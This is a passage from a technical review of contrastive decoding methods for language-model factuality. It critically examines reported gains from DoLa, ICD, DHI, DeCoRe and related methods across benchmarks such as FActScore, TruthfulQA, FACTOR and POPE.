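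This would be the best biography result for a contrastive method if the comparison were sound, but Guo and colleagues probably graded only their own method and copied the other scores from Zhang and colleagues. The figures for greedy decoding, DoLa, two-model contrast and ICD are exactly the same in both papers. Guo and colleagues may have used a different version of ChatGPT as the checker than Zhang and colleagues did. Because scores differ so much between checkers, DHI's 1.8-point lead over ICD can't be interpreted, and its 4.3-point lead over greedy decoding is uncertain too.

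It's also unclear why DHI scored higher. DHI is supposed to work without false training data, but Guo and colleagues write that for this test they trained the second model on 3,500 biographies that ChatGPT had altered to contain false information, the same kind and number that ICD used. DHI used two passes in batches of 128 (about 55 updates), while ICD used 15 passes in batches of 32 (about 1,640). If the paper's description is accurate, the higher score may come from a shorter and differently tuned training run.

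### DoLa on well-known people and medical questions

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa's longer outputs on reasoning problems and had GPT-4 rate its chat answers, but they didn't check individual claims. The main test of that kind comes from *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), in which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used DoLa as one of the baselines for a rival method. They had models write several answers to the same request, scored each one with FActScore's procedure and trained the models to prefer the more accurate answers.

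They used 7B models and two tasks: short biographies of well-known people and questions about common medical conditions. The SFT models below had only been fine-tuned on examples of the task. Each cell shows the change from ordinary decoding to DoLa:

| Task and model | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, LLaMA SFT | 13.8 → 11.8 | 12.2 → 3.8 | 56.8 → 75.4 |
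| Biographies, Llama 2 SFT | 12.2 → 13.4 | 5.2 → 5.8 | 70.1 → 69.6 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 → 21.0 | 6.4 → 5.2 | 74.8 → 80.2 |
| Medical, LLaMA SFT | 10.8 → 8.0 | 6.3 → 5.9 | 63.0 → 57.6 |
| Medical, Llama 2 SFT | 11.8 → 9.7 | 6.8 → 4.4 | 63.5 → 69.0 |
| Medical, Llama 2 Chat | 9.6 → 11.5 | 5.5 → 8.3 | 63.6 → 58.2 |

DoLa's largest gain on long text is nearly 19 points, on LLaMA's biographies. With DoLa, the average biography shrank from about 26 claims to 16, losing two correct claims and eight incorrect ones. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography are less accurate, so shorter text would raise the score somewhat even if the model were no better at choosing facts.

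The other results are inconsistent. On every model, DoLa raised either the biography score or the medical score and lowered the other. A method that generally brought out facts should improve both.

The samples are also small. The test set has 59 people and 50 medical conditions, but the average claim counts for these models are all, within rounding, whole numbers divided by 32, so each probably comes from only 32 answers. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across answers, the standard error of a difference would be about 5 points, or less if the answers were paired. Only LLaMA's gain on biographies is clearly larger than that.

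On biographies by Llama-2-7B-Chat, DoLa lowered the score by 2.5 points in Zhang and colleagues' test and raised it by 5.4 in Tian and colleagues' test. The tests covered different people and used different checkers and DoLa settings. Refusals should affect Tian and colleagues' result less because the people in their test are well known. This makes it a cleaner measure of accuracy, but its sample is much smaller.

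Tian and colleagues also compared FActScore with human grading. For the LLaMA model, factuality training improved biographies by 26 points according to human graders and 25 points according to FActScore. On the medical questions, the improvements were 18 and 27 points. FActScore can therefore detect a large improvement, even in a model trained to score well on it, but its estimate of the size can be off by about 9 points. The human graders didn't assess DoLa's answers.

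Factuality training did better than DoLa on biographies from all three models, with a 20-point lead on Llama 2 SFT. Adding DoLa to a factuality-trained model raised the share of correct claims by 1 to 6 points in three of four cases and lowered it by 3 points in the fourth.

In *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, Malon and Zhu (2024) tested Llama-2-13B-Chat on news summaries, where the facts are in the prompt and the model only has to report them accurately. They used 175 articles from each of two datasets and three automatic measures of how well a summary agrees with its article. DoLa scored slightly below greedy decoding on all three measures for both datasets, but the differences are at most 0.02 on scales from 0 to 1, so DoLa probably made no difference. This isn't surprising, since DoLa is meant to bring out knowledge from a model's later layers.

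### What FActScore misses

FActScore measures precision but not recall, the share of the important facts that a text includes. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she got back into the line of succession. A method could therefore raise its score by making only the safest claims. The number of claims is a partial check, and by that measure ICD and DHI didn't gain by writing less. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) studies this trade-off between precision and the number of facts. It trains a model to write at the level of factual precision the user requests, and it reports the number of facts next to the FActScore.

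The number of claims can be misleading because the splitting step produces many trivial ones, each of which counts as much as a date of birth. In one of the examples given to the splitting model, a sentence about a music producer yields "He is successful" and "Willie Nelson is an artist". Another yields two claims that an actor appeared in small and supporting roles, one with the decade and one without.

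The treatment of these side claims can change a score considerably. Min and colleagues give an example sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances that splits into eight claims. Human graders found four supported and two unsupported. They marked the other two irrelevant because each only says that a programme is a TV show, and the claim that Garcia appeared in that programme was unsupported. The sentence scores 50% if irrelevant claims count against it, as they do in the human scores, and 67% if they are left out. An automatic checker that can only answer "true" or "false" might accept both irrelevant claims, for a score of 75%.

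Human annotators don't always split sentences into claims the way the model does. They divided the model's claims further in 18% of cases and merged some in 34%. Min and colleagues used InstructGPT to split sentences, while Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT, so scores from the two papers aren't strictly comparable even for the same text. The problem is smaller within one paper, unless a decoding method changes sentence structure.

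A model can also confuse people who share a name. When asked about John Estes, one system described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. The claims were about a real person, but none counted as supported because the checker compares claims only with the requested person's page. It therefore cannot distinguish a mix-up from an invention. Contrastive decoding could lower the score by making the model favour the better-known of two people, without making it invent more.

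Wikipedia is also incomplete. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about obscure people and searched the rest of the web for evidence. They found support for three, including one about a memoir that the person's Wikipedia page doesn't mention. The resulting error is modest and should affect all decoding methods about equally.

The checker can also change, because the ChatGPT version of FActScore, like GPT-judge, depends on a model that OpenAI can withdraw. *OpenFActScore* (2025) reimplements both the splitting and the checking with open models, so researchers can use the same version years later. Rerunning greedy decoding, ICD and DHI with one such version would show whether DHI's lead depends on the checker.

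### Later metrics

Three metrics from 2024 address some of these problems. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, drops irrelevant ones and checks the rest with Google searches instead of a single Wikipedia page. Its developers also released LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, and a score that includes a form of recall. If a response has $S$ supported claims, a precision of $P$ and at least one supported claim, then

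$$F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of supported claims a reader is assumed to want. Take a response with 10 claims, all supported, and another with 40 claims, of which 30 are supported. FActScore prefers the first by 100% to 75%. With $K = 40$, the first gets 0.40 and the second 0.75. A refusal gets zero, so a method can't raise its average by declining difficult requests. The choice of $K$ affects the ranking, however, and the score still doesn't check whether a response includes the most important facts.

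VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which makes it more suitable for text that mixes facts with opinion or advice. Core selects a set of distinct, informative claims before scoring, so repeated or trivial claims no longer raise the score. Neither deals with refusals, which seem to matter most in the Llama 2 results.

Tian and colleagues ran their DoLa comparison before these metrics existed, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report results with them. For ICD and DHI, the only evidence from checking individual claims is therefore one FActScore result each, on the same 7B model. ICD also has some support from GPT-4's pairwise comparison of biographies, which favoured it over greedy decoding on factuality.

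## Larger and preference-tuned models

Many of the largest gains so far come from the original LLaMA models of early 2023, and most of the other results come from models with about 7 billion parameters. The models people use now are often much larger, and nearly all have had preference tuning. Either difference might stop the gains from carrying over, but neither explains the results well. DoLa's gains mostly disappear on models newer than the original LLaMA, whether the models are base or tuned, small or large. Some other contrastive methods still raise multiple-choice scores on large, tuned models.

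### Do the gains shrink with size?

DoLa seems to need a model of some minimum size, since it pushed GPT-2 Medium's FACTOR scores below the level of guessing. Between 7 and 65 billion parameters, its gain on generated TruthfulQA answers stayed between 12 and 17 points with no steady trend. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* reports a rerun of DoLa on the same four LLaMA models, with the two largest at reduced numerical precision to save memory. The table shows the change from ordinary scoring, in percentage points:

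| Score | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC1 | +9.3 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| MC3 | +9.9 | +10.5 | +8.4 | +7.9 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | +3.8 | +3.7 | +0.7 | −1.7 |
| FACTOR, news | +3.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +0.7 |

The FACTOR rows are the best evidence that DoLa's gains shrink as models get larger. The Wikipedia set has nearly 3,000 examples, and the gain on it fell similarly in the original experiments, from 3.6 points at 7B to 0.2 at 65B. The MC1 gain falls sharply between 7B and 13B but not after that, and the MC3 gain declines only a little.

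ICD shows the opposite trend. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised MC1 by 8.7 points on the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat, 9.7 on the 13B version and 13.3 on the 70B version. The three models score almost the same without ICD (37.6, 37.8 and 37.7), so the larger gains don't come from a lower starting point. The gain is 4.6 points larger at 70B than at 7B, or about 1.3 standard errors if one treats the four scores as independent. The true error is probably smaller because the models answered the same questions, but the trend is still uncertain. The evidence for it is also limited to multiple-choice scores from a model family released in 2023. Zhang and colleagues' main FActScore results for ICD cover only the 7B model, so we don't know whether its small gain on biographies also grows with model size.

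The two-model contrast can help or hurt a large model. MC1 fell by 4.0 points when Zhang and colleagues subtracted the 7B Llama 2 chat model from the 70B one, but rose by 8.2 points when Gema and colleagues subtracted Llama-3-8B-Instruct from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The size ratio is about the same in both pairs, but the two Llama 2 models start with nearly equal MC1 scores, while the larger Llama 3 model starts 10 points above the smaller one. Subtracting the small model can only amplify differences between the two, so it makes sense that the contrast helped in the family where the larger model was more truthful by this measure.

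DeCoRe, which switches off retrieval heads, also did better on the larger Llama 3 model, lowering MC1 by 1.0 point at 8B and raising it by 4.4 points at 70B. So contrastive gains don't always shrink as models grow.

### DoLa on newer base models

The widest test of DoLa across model families comes from Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*. They ran it on ten models from seven families, apparently all base models, and kept the final softmax that Chuang and colleagues had left out. For each model they tried four ranges of layers, then six values of the plausibility threshold $\alpha$ with the best range. They reported the setting with the highest MC1 score, or the highest accuracy on FACTOR's news subset:

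| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.7 → 31.8 | 40.6 → 52.0 | 58.5 → 62.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 22.5 → 26.1 | 37.2 → 52.5 | 51.3 → 48.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.5 → 28.9 | 43.4 → 43.9 | 72.2 → 72.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6 → 31.6 | 48.1 → 48.2 | 75.8 → 76.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 25.1 → 25.1 | 39.6 → 39.5 | 66.6 → 66.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.0 → 31.7 | 48.8 → 48.8 | 75.6 → 75.9 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69.3 → 68.4 |
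| Llama-2-70B | 35.0 → 34.0 | 52.4 → 53.7 | 83.2 → 82.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 36.8 → 35.4 | 58.2 → 55.8 | 84.8 → 85.7 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 44.2 → 39.2 | 62.6 → 46.0 | 82.2 → 82.4 |

Only LLaMA-7B had sizeable gains on all three scores. Pythia, a family of research models also from early 2023, improved on TruthfulQA but scored lower on FACTOR. On the other eight models, DoLa changed little or lowered the TruthfulQA scores, even though choosing the best setting on the test itself should inflate its results.

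Some of the published figures conflict. In the appendix, Qwen-2-7B's baseline is identical to its DoLa result with one range of layers on all three TruthfulQA scores. This looks like a copying error, so the table above uses the rounded TruthfulQA figures from the main text for that model. The main text and appendix also differ by about 2 points on the baselines of the two 70B Llama models, but DoLa doesn't raise MC1 in either version.

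Preference tuning can't easily explain these results, because the models appear not to have had any. The scores for Llama-2-7B, for example, match those Zhang and colleagues found for its base version and are far below those for the chat version. Model size can't explain the results either, since five of the eight models are about as large as LLaMA-7B.

### A conflicting rerun

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection* seems to contradict this. Besides the four LLaMA models, the paper covers Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-2. DoLa raised MC1 on all six, by 4 to 7 points. On Mistral-7B, where Da Silva and colleagues found no change, MC1 rose by 4.3 points and MC2 by 8.3.

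The scoring rule is the most likely reason for the disagreement. The rerun follows Chuang and colleagues' evaluation protocol, which omits the softmax on TruthfulQA. When Da Silva and colleagues omitted it, DoLa's MC2 score rose from 48.2 to 62.8 on Mistral-7B and from 48.8 to 63.4 on Llama-3-8B. They could produce similar gains without any contrast by adding a constant to the ordinary logits.

The pattern of scores supports this explanation. On nine of the ten models in the rerun, DoLa's MC2 score is between 55 and 59, whatever the model's size or family. The exception is Gemma-2-2B, with an MC2 of 3.0 and an MC1 of 34.3. The MC2 figure is almost certainly a misprint or a numerical failure, because every question a model gets right under MC1 also adds substantially to its MC2 score. It isn't certain that the rerun left out the softmax, though. For LLaMA-7B, Chuang and colleagues got an MC2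 of 52.2 with the softmax and 63.8 without it, and the rerun's 56.5 lies between the two.

The FACTOR results are more favourable to DoLa. It raised the scores of five of the six additional models by 2.8 to 5.1 points on Wikipedia passages, where the answer options are too similar in length for a length bonus to matter much. On news passages, the gains for Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B were 0.0 and 0.3 points, which agrees with Da Silva and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, though they didn't test the Wikipedia set. So DoLa may still help some newer base models a little on Wikipedia text, although it cut Gemma-2-2B's score by 12 points there and by 21 on news.

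### Sun's controlled study

Sun tested tuned models more directly. The study covers 15 methods, including DoLa, two-model contrast, inference-time intervention, three learned add-ons and several prompting techniques. Its main models are Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it includes some tests on a 1B and a 70B Llama model. The three benchmarks are TruthfulQA, 500 questions from HaluEval and 500 from TriviaQA.

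Sun's six controls target ways in which a gain can be misleading:

- Learned methods train on 512 HaluEval examples, so that they never see TruthfulQA.
- Judges from two model families grade the answers.
- Every method competes with simple changes to the sampling settings.
- Separate scores cover answers of similar length and answers that aren't refusals.
- Confidence intervals come from resampling the questions 10,000 times.
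- Three random seeds show how much a score varies between runs, which was about 1.3 points.

The table gives the share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers that the judge marked both truthful and informative. The intervals are for the difference from greedy decoding on the full benchmark.

| Method | 100 questions | All 817 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 59 | 61.1 | – |
| Sampling at temperature 0.3 | 61 | 62.1 | −1.6 to +3.5 |
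| DoLa, best of seven settings | 58 | – | – |
| Two-model contrast | 57 | – | – |
| Inference-time intervention | 56 | – | – |
| TRACE-LD adapter | 60 | 59.1 | −4.9 to +1.1 |
| Self-critique | 71 | 64.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.3, which favours the most probable tokens more strongly than usual, did as well as any method that changes token scores and requires no extra computation. In a separate sweep, all seven DoLa settings scored between 58% and 60%, compared with about 61% for greedy decoding. The settings included early, middle and late ranges of layers as well as three fixed layers, so a poor choice of range probably doesn't explain DoLa's failure here.

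Sun's conclusion that reported gains shrink under strict controls goes further than the evidence on contrastive decoding. Sun ran nearly all of the controls on the adapter, including the second judge, the length and refusal checks and the full benchmark, but tested DoLa and the two-model contrast only in the 100-question comparison and the sweeps. Both are Sun's own versions, since the official DoLa code doesn't support Llama 3. The study doesn't name the model that the two-model contrast subtracts.

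A comparison on 100 questions can reliably detect only large effects. If two methods' verdicts differ on about one question in five, as they did for greedy decoding and the adapter, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 12 points. The result is therefore evidence against a gain as large as DoLa's original ones, but the comparison could easily miss a gain of 5 points. Results from so few questions are also unstable. Self-critique, in which the model reviews and rewrites its own answer, led greedy decoding by 12 points on 100 questions but by only 3.1 on the full set.

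Sun gives 4.8 points as the smallest reliably detectable effect, but says in one place that this is for 817 questions and in another that it is for 200. The figure fits 817 much better, because with 200 questions and the same rate of disagreement, only a difference of about 9 points would be reliably detectable.

The study's most striking comparison, a 7.5-point gain that becomes a 2.0-point loss, applies only to the adapter. Sun attributes most of the change to training on TruthfulQA questions, with an overlap of 27%. But another table lists a 1.5-point loss at the same overlap, and Sun doesn't explain the difference.

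The study also can't show how tuning affects a method's gain. Sun lists the base version of Llama-3-8B among the models but reports no scores for it. Sun also says the results don't show that these methods fail on base models. A direct test would run the same method on the base and tuned versions of one model, with the same questions, prompt and judge.

Comparisons between papers can only partly replace that test. With the softmax in place, DoLa changed each of the base Llama-3-8B's three multiple-choice scores by at most 0.3 points. In Gema and colleagues' experiments, it changed the Instruct version's scores by less than 1 point. DoLa therefore had almost no effect before or after tuning.

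### Methods that still change tuned models

Contrastive decoding can raise multiple-choice scores after tuning, as ICD did on three tuned 7B models. *PruneCD*, which contrasts a model with a copy that lacks some of its layers, raised MC1 on all four tuned models tested, by 0.8 points on the 1B Llama model, 5.1 on the 3B, 4.2 on the 8B and 1.0 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. DoLa changed MC1 by between −2.8 and +2.2 points on the same models and lowered MC2 on all four.

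PruneCD's effect on factual recall is small but fairly consistent. TriviaQA scores rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points on the four models. The three Llama models still gained 0.5 to 0.8 points when PruneCD used the same settings for every task, so tuning the settings separately for TriviaQA doesn't explain the gains. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.6 points. These larger gains suggest that the contrast mostly improves general performance, more than factual recall specifically.

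LayerCake, Wu and colleagues' method of blocking attention to certain words, raised MC1 by 3.5 points on Llama-2-7B, 4.3 on Llama-2-13B and 5.5 on Llama-3-8B. In their experimental setup, Wu and colleagues don't specify whether they used base or chat versions, and their baseline score for Llama-2-7B matches neither version's score in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

LayerCake also raised Llama-2-7B's exact match (EM) score on TriviaQA from 41.1 to 51.1, by far the largest gain in factual recall for any of these methods. EM normally requires the whole output to equal an accepted answer, so F1, which measures word overlap, should be at least as high. But Wu and colleagues' F1 scores are lower than their EM scores, so they seem to have counted an output as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere, which favours longer outputs. F1 rose by 5.4 points, about half as much as EM, which would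 still be an important result if other researchers could reproduce it.

DeCoRe has its clearest effect when the model must rely on text in the prompt:

| Task | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, factual consistency | 47.6 → 66.1 | 61.3 → 65.5 |
| MemoTrap | 65.9 → 74.1 | 68.5 → 74.1 |
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 → 66.1 | 76.1 → 79.8 |

MemoTrap tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with a phrase it has memorized. In NQ-Swap, Gema and colleagues give the model a document in which another name has replaced the correct answer, and the model must repeat that name. A higher score therefore means the model follows the document more closely, even when the document is wrong. These gains show that a contrast can change a tuned model's output substantially, but they aren't gains in factual accuracy. All three gains are smaller on the larger model.

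The two-model contrast instead lowered scores on such tasks. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the NQ-Swap score fell from 76.1 to 68.4, and the score on ordinary questions with a supporting document fell from 71.1 to 65.8. Given these losses and those on TriviaQA and similar tests, the method's 8-point MC1 gain is a weak reason to use it.

### Why DoLa stopped working

Sun suggests that tuned models leave less room for improvement, but this does not explain every case in which DoLa gained nothing. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason before it answers, added only 2 points where the baseline was 90%. But it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 61% to 73% on TruthfulQA, and DoLa gained nothing on that model. OLMo-7B is an even clearer counterexample. DoLa left its MC1 score unchanged at 25.1 but raised LLaMA-7B's by 6 points from a slightly higher baseline of 25.7.

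Contrastive decoding may also help preference-tuned models less because tuning has already made truthful answers more probable. Sun considers this plausible, and it is a reasonable explanation for methods that reinforce what tuning teaches. It can't be the main explanation for DoLa's failures, since DoLa fails on base models too. Tuning also left room for improvement on Llama 2, where subtracting the base model from the chat model raised MC1 by another 4.2 points.

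The best explanation is that the early layer DoLa subtracts gives almost every token in the vocabulary the same tiny probability. *PruneCD* measured the entropy of that layer's predictions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over 1,000 TriviaQA prompts. Entropy measures how spread out the predictions are and is highest when every token has the same probability. For Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the maximum is 11.76. The average entropy was 11.75 for the layer DoLa selected and 1.37 for the full model.

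Subtracting such a prediction only adds nearly the same bonus, about 11.8, to every token's score. Softmax cancels this bonus, but without softmax the bonus favours long answers. This would explain both the near-zero effects on Llama 3 and the gains in papers that omit the softmax. It also suggests that when DoLa substantially changes what a Llama 3.1 model writes, the repetition penalty may be the cause.

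Da Silva and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by tracking the probabilities of correct and incorrect answer tokens through the layers. In the models they examined, both probabilities stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. An earlier layer therefore couldn't help separate correct answers from incorrect ones, contrary to DoLa's assumption.

The reason the original LLaMA behaves differently is less clear. Da Silva and colleagues suspected the second stage of pretraining that many recent models go through, but OLMo's checkpoints from before and after that stage looked the same, and the sharp late rise was already visible after 100 billion tokens of training. They also found no pattern in features such as vocabulary size and number of layers, and left the amount and quality of training data as a possible explanation. Gemma-2-9B is unusual because its early layers already give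 one token a probability near 1. If Gemma-2-2B is similar, DoLa would be subtracting confident predictions based on little information, which might explain the large drops on FACTOR. A simple further test would be to measure the early layers' entropy on the original LLaMA-7B.

Settings chosen for older models explain little of DoLa's lack of gains on newer ones. Sun and, separately, Da Silva and colleagues tried many alternatives and found none that helped the newer Llama models. A poor choice of layers can still lower scores sharply. On FACTOR's news passages, Qwen-2-72B scored 82.2 under ordinary scoring, 80.8 when DoLa used the lowest quarter of the layers and 61.9 when it used the highest quarter. Some of DoLa's worst published results may therefore come from a poor choice of layers, although a better choice would mostly have only returned the score to the baseline.

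### Frontier models

None of these studies tests a 2026 frontier model, so there is no direct evidence on whether contrastive decoding would make the best current systems more factual. Most of the models tested are from 2024 or earlier, and the newest are probably the open GPT-OSS models in Google Research's comparison with DoLa.

Closed models are hard for outside researchers to test because their developers don't release the weights. DoLa needs predictions from the model's intermediate layers, DeCoRe and PruneCD need to switch off parts of the model, and ICD needs a second model with the same vocabulary, normally a fine-tuned copy. A two-model contrast needs less access. An API that returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens would often cover every token that passes the plausibility constraint. But the researcher would still need a weaker model with the same tokenizer, and would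 have to request the output one token at a time.

Many current models also reason at length before they answer, but almost all the results above are for direct answers. The closest evidence comes from Gema and colleagues' tests on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts. They asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to reason first and gave it no documents. Greedy decoding and DoLa both scored 20.2%, DeCoRe scored 20.6% and the two-model contrast scored 17.2%. Reasoning helped far more than any of the contrastive methods, raising the greedy decoding score from 11.8% to 20.2%.

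## Whether the contrast itself causes the gain

A contrastive method's gain could come from the subtraction or from the changes that accompany it, such as the plausibility constraint, a repetition penalty and tuned settings. In two studies of models that process images and text, simple controls without a contrast reproduced most of the gains. Researchers have tested text-only models less thoroughly, and whether the contrast causes the gain in those models depends on the benchmark.

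### How to separate the parts

The simplest test adds one part at a time to ordinary decoding, for example the constraint without the subtraction. The reverse test sets the weight on the second predictor to zero in the full method, which removes only the subtraction. Both tests are necessary because the parts interact. Under greedy decoding, the constraint alone changes nothing, but the subtraction without the constraint can lead to nonsense tokens.

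Another kind of test keeps the subtraction but replaces the weaker predictions with predictions from a random layer, noise or a constant. If the replacement works just as well, the method may still raise the score, but not for the reason its designers give.

### Sampling with the constraint alone

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) ran such tests in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. They used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. "Yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions. They examined three methods that contrast a model's normal predictions with its predictions under worse conditions. Visual contrast creates those conditions by adding noise to the image, instruction contrast by adding a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding by keeping only the image details that received little attention.

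Many papers on these methods use random sampling as the baseline, and the constraint makes sampling more like greedy decoding. In one example, LLaVA-v1.5-7B was asked about a cell phone that wasn't in the image. It gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so plain sampling answers incorrectly 8.8% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is 9.1%, so the constraint removes "Yes" and the model always answers correctly.

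Yin and colleagues compared the methods on three models and three sets of questions about images from GQA, a visual question-answering dataset. On average across the nine comparisons, the constraint alone raised sampling accuracy by 1.4 points. Visual contrast, which includes the constraint, raised it by 2.0 points, self-introspective decoding by 1.2 and instruction contrast by 0.9. The subtraction therefore added 0.6 points to the constraint's gain in visual contrast, but reduced that gain by 0.2 points in self-introspective decoding and 0.5 in instruction contrast.

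The constraint doesn't match visual contrast everywhere, though. On images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored as follows. The columns differ in whether the absent objects are random, common, or likely to appear alongside objects in the image:

| Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 83.6 | 82.4 | 80.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint | 85.4 | 84.1 | 81.8 |
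| Sampling with the constraint and visual contrast | 87.8 | 85.8 | 81.1 |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |

The constraint closes only about half of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding. On a yes-or-no question, it removes the less likely answer only when that answer's probability is below about 9%, so the model still samples between the two answers on closer questions. Adding visual contrast raises the score by another 2 points on the first two sets but lowers it by 0.7 on the third. Averaged over all three, greedy decoding still scores slightly higher than sampling with both the constraint and the contrast, at 85.5 compared with 84.9.

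### One constant for every question

Visual contrast also helps on some POPE questions under greedy decoding, where the constraint can't be the reason. Yin and colleagues attribute this gain to a shift toward answering "Yes". On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "Yes" only 39% of the time under greedy decoding. Visual contrast raised that to 46% and increased accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial GQA questions, where the model already said "Yes" too often, visual contrast lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

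Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested this explanation more directly. On a yes-or-no question, the model's choice depends only on the difference between two logits, $m = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$. A contrastive method adds a different amount to $m$ on each question, depending on the image. Bendre and colleagues replaced that amount with a constant $b$, so the model answers "Yes" whenever

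$$m + b > 0$$

On 9,000 COCO questions, greedy decoding with LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 85.5%. The best constant, 0.84, raised this to 86.9%. It makes the model answer "Yes" when the probability of "Yes" is above 30% instead of 50%. Bendre and colleagues also took each method's average effect and applied it equally to every question:

| Method | Accuracy with the contrast | Accuracy with its average as a constant |
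|---|---|---|
| Visual contrast | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| Instruction contrast | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 85.9 | 86.4 |

The best constant beats all three methods, but Bendre and colleagues chose it on the same questions they tested it on. The constants in the table avoid this problem because they come from each method's average effect, without using the correct answers. Two of the three still do better than the contrast they replace. The result covers one model on one image source, where the model said "Yes" too rarely to begin with. Where it says "Yes" too often, the same constant would probably lower accuracy.

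Higher POPE accuracy doesn't necessarily mean fewer hallucinations. Under greedy decoding, the model reported an absent object on about 257 questions and missed a real one on about 1,047. A positive constant can only change answers from "No" to "Yes", so it raises accuracy by correcting some of the misses, while the number of hallucinated objects stays the same or rises.

Bendre and colleagues conclude that the contrast carries no useful information about hallucinations. This is convincing for visual contrast, which pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated "Yes" answers further toward "Yes", but too strong for self-introspective decoding. That method pushed correct answers toward "Yes" more than hallucinated ones, and the shift distinguished the two 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. Bendre and colleagues discount this because hallucination explains under 3% of the variation in the shift. But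 only 7% of the "Yes" answers were hallucinations, so hallucination would explain little of the variation even if the shift were fairly informative.

### Captions without a contrast

Bendre and colleagues also asked three models to describe 500 images and counted the captions that mention at least one absent object. Lower percentages are better:

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
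|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the constraint | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Visual contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

With 500 images, differences of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance, but the pattern is fairly consistent. Greedy decoding did best on every model. On the two newer models, the constraint alone came close to greedy decoding, and adding either contrast made the captions worse.

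Replacing visual contrast with random noise of a similar size, while keeping the constraint, lowered LLaVA's rate from 57.2 to 51.4. Bendre and colleagues do not make clear whether the noise differed between tokens. If they added the same random number to every token at a given step, softmax would cancel it, leaving only the constraint.

### What carries over to text

The objection about sampling doesn't apply to results from text generated with greedy decoding. The most probable token always passes the constraint as Li and colleagues define it, so greedy decoding picks the same token with or without it. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their generated TruthfulQA answers, so the constraint alone can't explain DoLa's gains there.

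The constraint could explain some of the results on Vicuna QA, a set of chatbot questions for which GPT-4 rated the answers. Chuang and colleagues sampled those answers at a temperature of 0.7, and the constraint would have removed improbable tokens from DoLa's answers but not from the baseline's. That might be one reason GPT-4 also rated DoLa's text as more grammatical and cohesive on three of the four models. The right baseline would be sampling with the constraint alone. Sun's low-temperature baseline is a similar check for instruction-tuned models.

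The constraint can change multiple-choice results even without sampling, because the floor of −1000 can reverse the ranking of two answers without any contrast. Chuang and colleagues don't report ordinary scoring with this floor, and none of the later reruns of DoLa seems to include it. Adding this test would take little extra computation, since the script already calculates everything it needs.

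The finding about constants carries over most directly to yes-or-no tasks in text. In *SH2*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models whether news summaries from HaluEval contained hallucinations. Their method raised Llama-2-7B's harmonic mean of the accuracies on false and correct summaries from 19.9 to 50.4, but random guessing would score 50. The other published figures imply that the original model flagged 11% of the false summaries and 15% of the correct ones, and that with SH2 it flagged 48% and 47%. The model reported hallucinations much more often but still barely distinguished false summaries from correct ones. Adding a constant to one answer could probably have had the same effect.

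A similar control for generated answers would match refusal rates. Researchers could use greedy decoding, add a constant to the logit of the first word of "I have no comment", and adjust the constant until the model refuses as often as it does with DoLa. For LLaMA-33B, this would show how much of the 17-point gain in the truth-and-information score comes from refusing less often.

### Does it matter which layer DoLa subtracts?

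Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on FACTOR with randomly chosen layers, and with one fixed layer that they picked by validation:

| Model and subset | Ordinary | Random layers | Fixed layer | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, News | 58.3 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
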